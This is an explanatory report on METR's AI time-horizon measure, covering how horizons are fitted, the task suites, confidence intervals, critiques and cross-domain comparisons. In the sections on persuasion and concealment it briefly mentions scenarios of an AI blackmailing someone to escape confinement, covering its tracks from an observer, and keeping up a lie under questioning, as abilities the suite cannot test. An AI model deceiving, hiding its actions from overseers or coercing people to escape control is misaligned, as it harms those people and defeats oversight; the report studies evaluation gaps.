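# What AI time-horizon measures cover and what they miss

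## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person with little prior context takes to do it. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, a curve fitted to its test results puts its chance of success at 50% on a task that takes such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes the best-known series of results.

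The founding paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), plotted the horizons of a dozen leading models against their release dates and found a steady exponential rise. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors now search this chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their scores. Many of these readers treat the chart as a measure of AI progress as a whole, although its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

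### Why METR wanted a new measure

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored by the share a model solves. Models do poorly on a new benchmark at first, but developers improve them, and before long the leading models all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Kwa and colleagues also objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems with little economic value, and that their makers often pick problems because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with people. They added that no single benchmark could place GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, so anyone describing progress between the two had to judge informally how much harder the newer tests were. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, said on episode 47 of the interview podcast AXRP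 that the project began because they wanted a y-axis that would outlast individual benchmarks.

Human time can serve as that axis because it applies to a three-second multiple-choice question as well as to an eight-hour programming project. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing the idea before their paper. Rein preferred human time to a ranking of problems by how few people can solve them, partly because that ranking hides a weakness in models. By 2025 models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, but they often failed at tasks only slightly harder than booking a flight. He thought that ranking problems by how long they take someone who already has the expertise comes closer to capturing something like agency, though he added that he did not want to over-claim.

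### From tasks to a success record

METR starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, the Software Atomic Actions, to measure models from before 2023. These take between one and 30 seconds.

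One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, aiming for a thirtyfold gain without breaking any of its functions. A computer can score every task, which is one reason Rein gave for concentrating on software.

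METR then hires professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The 2025 paper used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for its successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. Rein explained that the geometric mean keeps people who take far longer than others from dominating the result. METR leaves out failed attempts. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the team had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

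The AI system then attempts the same tasks through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its exchange with the computer. A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times per task. METR now uses six runs. If a task yields a graded score, the team converts it to success or failure using a threshold that represents human performance. Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight to keep one kind of problem from dominating the results.

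### The curve, with a worked example

The result is a long record of successes and failures, each attached to a human time. METR summarises it with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the AI system completes the task, and t is the human time of the task. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p), also called the log-odds. The other two quantities describe the AI system, and their values are those that best fit the record. The 50% time horizon, h, is in the same unit as t, and the slope, β, is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

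For a system with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, a 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or a success rate of about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the success rate is about 23%.

| Human time of the task | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | +2.4 | 92% |
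| 30 minutes | +1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | +0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length is two hours halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes. The same system therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability and about 24 minutes at 80%.

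A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. Some models fall well outside that range. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave METR's estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, the latter about the same as for older models. The 50% horizon is almost eleven times the 80% horizon, so β is about 0.4.

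Part of such a gap can come from the shape of the curve. In a note on limitations that METR published in January 2026, one of the founding paper's main authors explained that the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit long and short tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the author called it "kind of an afterthought". The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes.

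### Common misreadings

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long the task takes people. Many people misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error. An agent could also run for a whole day without achieving anything, which would not raise its horizon.

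A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. When METR refers to long tasks, it means work that can't be split up this way, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

According to METR, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks means something between always solving the same half of them and having an even chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives such a system a two-hour task doesn't know in advance which of these groups the task belongs to.

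For the same reason, a two-hour horizon does not mean that every task shorter than two hours can be delegated. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR does not publish horizons for reliability that high. In the worked example, the formula would put the 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, but that number is unreliable. The METR author estimated that a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

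### The current figures

Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. If the trend continued, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, though the researchers warned that the trend could change and might not apply to real work.

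In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, the version behind most of the figures in circulation. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them last eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Using this suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. METR corrected a statistical error in its measurements in March, so horizons from before then can differ from those on its current chart.

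Changing the task suite also shifts the scores of unchanged models. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, but Lee (2026), reading METR's chart in April, gave it as three hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR attributed most of the movement between versions to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because each horizon is specific to the suite used to measure it, comparing figures from two versions is risky.

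The highest result on Time Horizon 1.1 is "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, noted at the time that this is the upper limit of what the suite can measure. METR added a warning to the chart that same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the figure is best read as a lower bound.

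On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a further set of tasks, TH2. Its full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, while models did worse on the tasks that called for judgement.

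### Error bars, and why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by bootstrapping. It builds a new data set by drawing at random from the real one, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It draws task families first, then tasks within them, then individual runs, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval in effect shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

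Historically, the intervals around the estimates reached about a factor of two in each direction, but they have become much wider for the strongest models. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Lee reported an estimate of 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, along with Rein's warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

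This widening occurs because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, some that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks driving the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves many of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where the curve falls. A curve that crosses 50% at 12 hours may then fit the results almost as well as one that crosses at 40 hours, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks that a different sample could have left out. The lower bound stays fairly stable because many shorter tasks support it. Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the intervals by adding more long tasks, but within months the leading models had reached the limit of what that suite could measure too.

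The published confidence intervals also treat each human time as exactly known, although many rest on a few attempts and some on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis from November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the intervals grew by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts had a larger effect. If a person gives up after three hours, the task presumably takes longer than that, and including such attempts raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

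Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the same reanalysis. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors from the choice of tasks partly cancel for a similar reason, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted their trend more than the horizon of any particular model, and one model's lead of 10% or 20% over another means little.

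An error that grows with task length does distort the trend, however, because it affects the newest models most. The METR author relayed his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that most of the longer tasks have no human attempts, so if METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raised the related possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test it without more data. The seven-month doubling time for the whole period from 2019 is therefore more reliable than the much shorter doubling times for recent models, which depend heavily on the long tasks.

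### From the suite to other work

Even a perfectly precise horizon would describe only one collection of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on the use of AI inside the company, estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By contrast, a system with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 81% of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on in-house tasks at roughly nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

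These comparisons are rough, because the companies estimate human time in their own ways and their researchers sometimes give an agent a task that is ambiguous or has no solution. But the work is still AI research, close to the centre of what METR set out to test, and the success rates are far below what the benchmark would suggest. The suite is much further from testing some other abilities. None of its tasks involves a conversation with a person, for instance, so a model's horizon is no direct evidence of whether the model can persuade someone or keep up a lie under questioning. It is unclear what, if anything, a time horizon implies about abilities the tasks do not test.

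## Which work the task suites contain and which they leave out

Almost all the tasks behind METR's horizons come from HCAST, RE-Bench and Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). In all three, one person can do the work alone at a computer, and a program can score the result. METR chose such work for practical reasons, which also led it to leave out several abilities that matter for AI risk.

### The three collections

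HCAST is the largest of the three. The tasks that Kwa and colleagues took from it belong to 46 families and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In one task, which takes people 56 minutes, the solver receives example files in two data formats, works out the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a Python script that applies them. Each task comes with written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the answer. A solver can complete every task by typing commands alone. METR wanted realistic work that someone with a few years of experience could do, rather than the hardest tasks possible.

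The seven RE-Bench tasks are closer to research. In one, the solver has to find the best balance between a language model's size and the number of training steps, given a fixed computing budget. The solver may only run experiments that use less than a fiftieth of that budget, and has to extrapolate from them. People had eight hours per task to get the best score they could. An AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

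Each of the 66 SWAA questions represents one step in a programmer's day. One is the three-second question about the shell script. In others, the solver picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, sends an alert to the right team, or fills in one word of code. METR's staff wrote the questions without checking how models did on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

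SWAA no longer separates the leading models, because even the first version of GPT-4 got 98% of it right. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 65% of HCAST and 40% of RE-Bench, so a recent model's horizon depends on those two collections, and mostly on HCAST. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the dependence on HCAST. All 73 tasks METR added came from it, and it now supplies at least 155 of the suite's 228 tasks.

### What the selection rules exclude

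METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for people who want to contribute tasks, lists what METR looks for. Most entries are preferences that METR will waive for a good enough task, but one firm requirement is that the AI must not do anything dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that it had updated its suite without rigid selection criteria. Still, the preferences favour the same kind of work, as the guide's examples of unsuitable ideas and their replacements show.

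| Original idea | METR's objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Create a video game for people to play | A person has to score it, which may take a long time | Build a payment system that passes automated tests |
| Monitor a large company network and detect an attack | It needs many virtual machines | Work out from the logs when and how an attack happened |
| Exploit a flaw in a live website | It is unethical and illegal | Find and fix a flaw in a website on the test machine |
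| Persuade someone posing as a cybercrime victim to send Bitcoin | A person has to play the victim on every run | Build a phishing site that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange |

Each replacement is a sensible task, but it tests something narrower. In the second row, for example, the attack is over before the task begins, so the attacker can't react to the defender, and being slow doesn't hurt the defender.

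METR wants its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to the AI and to a person new to the project. This leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge, such as how a team usually does things or why an old piece of code looks the way it does. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee may be much faster. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on real repairs to METR's own code, one repair took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes.

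The tasks also have to be well specified, with a clear criterion of success. In an ordinary job, a manager may ask for a faster program while a customer wants a more reliable one, and part of the work is to find out which matters more or to get them to agree. METR tasks leave out this work because their designers settle the goal in advance and write it into the scoring program. Automatic scoring narrows the choice of tasks further because it favours answers in a fixed format. Kwa and colleagues recognised that this makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. A later section covers how much scores change when people do the grading.

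Cost also affects which tasks are included. METR prefers tasks that run on one virtual machine without a person taking part, which rules out most tasks that involve live interaction with other people. Cost is also one reason few tasks punish a single mistake. METR pays skilled people by the hour to attempt each task, and if one slip could ruin an eight-hour attempt, it would have to pay for many more attempts to get a usable human time. Kwa and colleagues added that few HCAST tasks, and none in SWAA, require careful use of a scarce resource, and that in most tasks nothing changes unless the solver changes it. A solver can usually try something, see it fail and try again with little penalty, which is not true of a negotiation or an attack on a defended network.

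### How messy the tasks are

To estimate how much these omissions matter, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness factors" that make real work harder than their tasks. They include a changing environment, a limited resource, an opponent who exploits weaknesses, and no way to check an answer along the way. Another is the possibility of irreversible mistakes, which applies if a fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the attempt. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the number of factors became the task's messiness score.

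The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional point lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points, relative to what task length alone would predict. The success rate on a task at the top of the suite's range would be almost 40 percentage points lower than on an average one. If the trend stayed linear, the success rate for writing a paper would be 47 to 96 percentage points lower. Success rates can't fall below zero, so the trend has to flatten at some point, but METR had no tasks that messy and could not observe where.

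The trend looked much less sensitive to messiness. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is fair evidence that moderate messiness lowers time horizons without slowing their growth. That evidence doesn't extend to work with a messiness score of 12, since even the messier half of the suite is fairly clean.

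The count is a rough measure. METR picked features that its researchers expected to trouble the models of the time, so the measured penalty may be too large and may not hold for later models. In one small experiment, making a task messier made it harder for people but easier for OpenAI's o1. The original task asked for a fact from "the AR report". The researchers scrambled the file names and no longer said which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

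### Persuasion, bargaining and concealment

METR explains in its guide that it is unlikely to accept persuasion tasks because human interaction and persuasion, though relevant to many of the ways AI could cause harm, are very hard to evaluate objectively. In the Bitcoin example, the original task tests whether a model can win someone's trust and get them to act against their own interests. The replacement tests whether it can copy a website, and a model could be excellent at one task and poor at the other.

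METR's *Bounty*, the call for tasks that the guide replaced in March 2024, listed cybercrime scenarios with a simulated victim as bad examples. It also favored everyday work over scenarios built around a particular danger, such as an AI that has to blackmail someone to escape confinement. The suites leave out bargaining for the same reason as persuasion, because it needs a counterpart who has their own interests and can refuse an offer.

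METR did want tasks that involve concealment, and the *Bounty* listed "covering your tracks" among the activities clearly related to possible harms. But a realistic test needs an observer who is looking for what is hidden and might notice it, and most METR tasks take place in an environment where nobody is watching. METR also prefers tasks that look harmless, because a model may refuse a task that looks malicious, which would leave its true ability unknown.

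The suite's cybersecurity tasks come closest to testing how a solver deals with other people. Many are capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden string of text. The solver has to work out what another person overlooked, but that person has already finished their part and won't notice the intrusion or respond to it. Kwa and colleagues also included five tasks that involve writing code to withstand an adversary. These contain real strategic opposition, but the solver competes only through code and doesn't have to convince anyone. METR's guide also gives spearphishing, which means researching a target and writing them a tailored fraudulent message, as an example of the tasks METR would like. Spearphishing is closer to persuasion, but writing a single message leaves out the conversation that follows.

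METR accepted these gaps because it wanted a broad measure of the ability to get things done, and it reasoned that an agent that fails almost everything on such a measure would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its guide, METR argues that if an agent could complete many kinds of multi-day expert projects, nobody could rule out danger by checking particular threats one at a time. In a 2024 guide to testing for autonomy, METR conceded that the tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models" and described what they measure as something like autonomous engineering and research at a professional level. The argument is reasonable for harms that require a lot of engineering. For a harm that works mainly through conversation, one must also assume that a model bad at engineering is bad at persuading people, and nothing in the suite can test that assumption.

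### Witkin's critique

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger humanity. His first objection concerns how realistic the tasks are. No model in the founding paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Because METR itself considers those tasks closer to real work, he thinks that should have been the headline result.

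Thomas Kwa doesn't dispute the gap in his January 2026 note on limitations for METR. He lists missing context, clear definitions and low messiness among the ways the tasks differ from real work, and explains that every benchmark has to trade realism against variety and cost. Witkin is right that the gap affects the level of the horizon, since a two-hour horizon on the suite would be shorter on messier tasks. But his 30% figure exaggerates the effect, because messier tasks also tend to be longer, and models would do worse on them for that reason alone. The objection is also weaker evidence about the trend, because models improved similarly on both halves.

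Witkin also considers it unscientific to generalise to all software engineers from the people METR timed, because they were few and came from one network. HCAST's human times came from 140 people, recruited mainly through the professional contacts of METR's staff, and he estimates that METR ended up with about three successful attempts per task. The participants earned between $50 and $100 an hour plus bonuses, so a slower worker earned more base pay.

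If the people METR timed were unusually slow, its human times are too long and so are its horizons. Bonuses for success and speed, including an extra payment for the fastest time on a task, encouraged them to work quickly. Kwa agreed that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, and that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. But he argued that errors in the human times affect the trend less. Adding random errors to those times changed the trend little, and because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, even an error that grows with length would not change the doubling time much.

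This defence is weaker for the recent acceleration, which depends on the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of them. It used estimates for the rest, where the main problem is that there is no sample of human times.

Witkin also points out that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in the founding paper. Eleven of them had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. METR asks in its own guide for tasks whose solutions nobody has posted, and Kwa did not address the point in his note. Memorised answers would lengthen the measured horizons. They would also steepen the trend if newer models had seen or retained more of them, but Witkin's count of families can't show whether this happened.

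### How to game the chart

*How to game the METR plot*, an online post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks in the suite were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most that year because the leading models' horizons fell within it. HCAST's documentation describes every task, and most of those around this length are capture-the-flag contests or machine learning problems. A company could therefore train its model on similar problems and raise its horizon without making the model better at much else. The post argues that companies already target these subjects, probably for other reasons, so the chart measures progress in exactly the areas they are focusing on. It does not accuse any company of deliberately training its model to raise its horizon.

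With so few tasks, one or two more successes can noticeably change a horizon. In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons, but this is a guess.

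Kwa largely accepted the criticism. He wrote that METR had prioritized the quality of tasks over their number, that about 170 had been enough at first, and that the size of the suite "is now becoming a problem". He also agreed that any task a computer can grade can become training material. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training, and he said this would be hard. Time Horizon 1.1 has more tasks, but they are of the same kind, so the same objection applies. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a later post, complains that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and the post describes it as obviously more capable.

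Having too few tasks mainly makes the estimated time horizon uncertain, whereas training models on the topics the suite covers can distort the trend. If models improve faster on contests and machine learning problems than on other work, the suite's doubling time will be too short for that other work, and adding more contests won't reveal the error. The choice of tasks can change the measured trend substantially. Time Horizon 1.1 kept most of the original tasks, yet METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The long-run growth is harder to attribute to task selection, because it covers several generations of models and a very wide range of task lengths.

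The same post suggested that the exponential trend might come partly from the S-shaped curve. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves also give an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over each doubling of length while the models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% overall and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon. Since a few percentage points on this set of tasks can double a horizon, it is important that the tasks resemble the work people want to draw conclusions about.

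### Problems that a suite like this cannot hold

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, another online critique, makes a more basic objection. Writing an automatic test requires knowing in advance what a correct solution looks like. The post calls problems that allow this "benchmarkable" and argues that they tend to be easier than others, since many important problems are hard because nobody yet knows what would count as solving them. AI companies can also train on any problem with a known criterion of success. A suite limited to benchmarkable problems would then overestimate AI systems in general. Naam similarly argues that mechanical scoring selects for cut-and-dried tasks.

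Another objection in the post is that hours of human work may not measure every kind of difficulty. Persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine would be extremely hard, but the difficulty comes from him and has little to do with how long the conversation takes. One of the founding paper's authors replied in the comments, citing its checks on messier tasks and on other software problems. Those checks support the trend within software, but they don't address the objection about people because none of them involved persuading anyone.

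METR has started to relax the rule on automatic scoring. According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 tasks include designing new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers graded the results, which brings back some of the judgement that the earlier rules had kept out. It is harder to add a person for the AI to interact with during a task, and without one the meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. In his note for METR, Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or could even do the person's job entirely on its own. He concluded that there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves that kind of exchange.

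## Human time as a measure of difficulty, in software and elsewhere

METR's formula assumes that tasks are harder for AI systems when they take people longer, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. If longer tasks were no harder, a two-hour horizon would not help anyone predict which tasks a system can do. If difficulty rose unevenly with human time, horizons would still rank AI systems correctly, but a rise from 5 to 10 minutes might be a much smaller improvement than a rise from 5 to 10 hours.

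Longer tasks can be expected to be harder because they usually have more steps, and one serious mistake at any step can ruin the result. A system with a 1% chance of making one at each step gets through 22 steps about 80% of the time, but through 69 steps only half the time. This reasoning applies only if the number of steps that depend on one another grows with the time a task takes. Some tasks take people a long time because there is a lot to read or type, which is not necessarily hard for an AI.

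### How regular the relation is in METR's suite

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's public data, which cover 26 AI systems and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve, f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of the AI system, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve f can never slope downwards, so a longer task can't count as easier, but it can be steep in some places and flat in others. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. All 26 systems share the same curve and the same β. METR had already tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each system, without improving on the straight line. In a fuller version of the model, each task also has its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve.

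The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task there is on average barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one, so a small rise in ability is enough to move a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold gain and covers the same distance on METR's chart, but it takes a much larger rise in ability. Nguyen and Fithian point out that systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have fairly similar success rates at every plotted task length, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

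To check that the bend was real, they repeatedly fitted the models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from all 26 systems together. The gains were largest for systems of GPT-4's generation, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these systems' corrected horizons fall outside METR's published confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the two models give almost the same horizons.

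The finding therefore changes the chart's earlier values more than its current ones, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But they see no reason why the relation should stay straight for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply without much improvement in the AI systems, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall.

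They also found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. Each ability estimate is based on a system's results across the whole suite, so one flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's chart may therefore measure how able the systems are better than it measures how long a task each one can handle.

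Human time also leaves a lot unexplained about individual tasks. If a system's chance of success depended only on task length, repeated runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. A system usually either can or can't do a particular task, often for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

### A checklist for construct validity

Construct validity is whether a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale that expresses AI ability in an outside unit such as human time:

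1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that solving them shows the ability in question?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability enough to describe the results, or would more numbers fit significantly better?
3. Does the unit have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks and captures something relevant, and have the researchers measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict which tasks AI systems fail? (They call this predictiveness.)
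5. Does an equal step along the scale mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere? (They call this comparability.)

They analyze only predictiveness and comparability, and assume good answers to the other three questions. Most published criticism of METR, including Witkin's objections to the tasks and the timings, concerns those three. On METR's suite, human time predicts AI success well overall, but not in the flat stretch. Because the rest of the scale behaves differently, comparability fails there too. Outside software, it is less certain that human time predicts AI success at all.

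### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to other kinds of task. The researchers chose nine benchmarks that had published AI scores and some way of estimating how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark gave results by task or by difficulty level, they fitted both the horizon and the slope. Many benchmarks give only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both, so for those the researchers assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, and found the horizon at which the formula would produce the published score. They also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

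The human times were often rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on competition mathematics problems, getting 24 of 28 right, and for programming puzzles he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. For self-driving, an hour on the road without the driver taking over counted as success at a one-hour task.

| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
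| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's suite | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

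METR's software results were typical of the reasoning tasks that models do well. Performance on computer-use tasks was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of the failures examined involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had described a sound plan, so much of the gap may come from poor perception and control. METR doubted that this explained the whole gap, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image.

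The self-driving figure covers only Tesla's system. It comes from reports by drivers, who may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thought that Waymo was probably far ahead but could not get the data it needed. The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. Researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and none of these benchmarks tests much of what managers or nurses do, though METR names those as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

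The differences are even larger outside the usual benchmarks. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The 2025 study cited a suggestion that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. A statement of a model's time horizon is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of task.

### When longer tasks are not much harder

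METR dropped a benchmark from the main comparison if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6.

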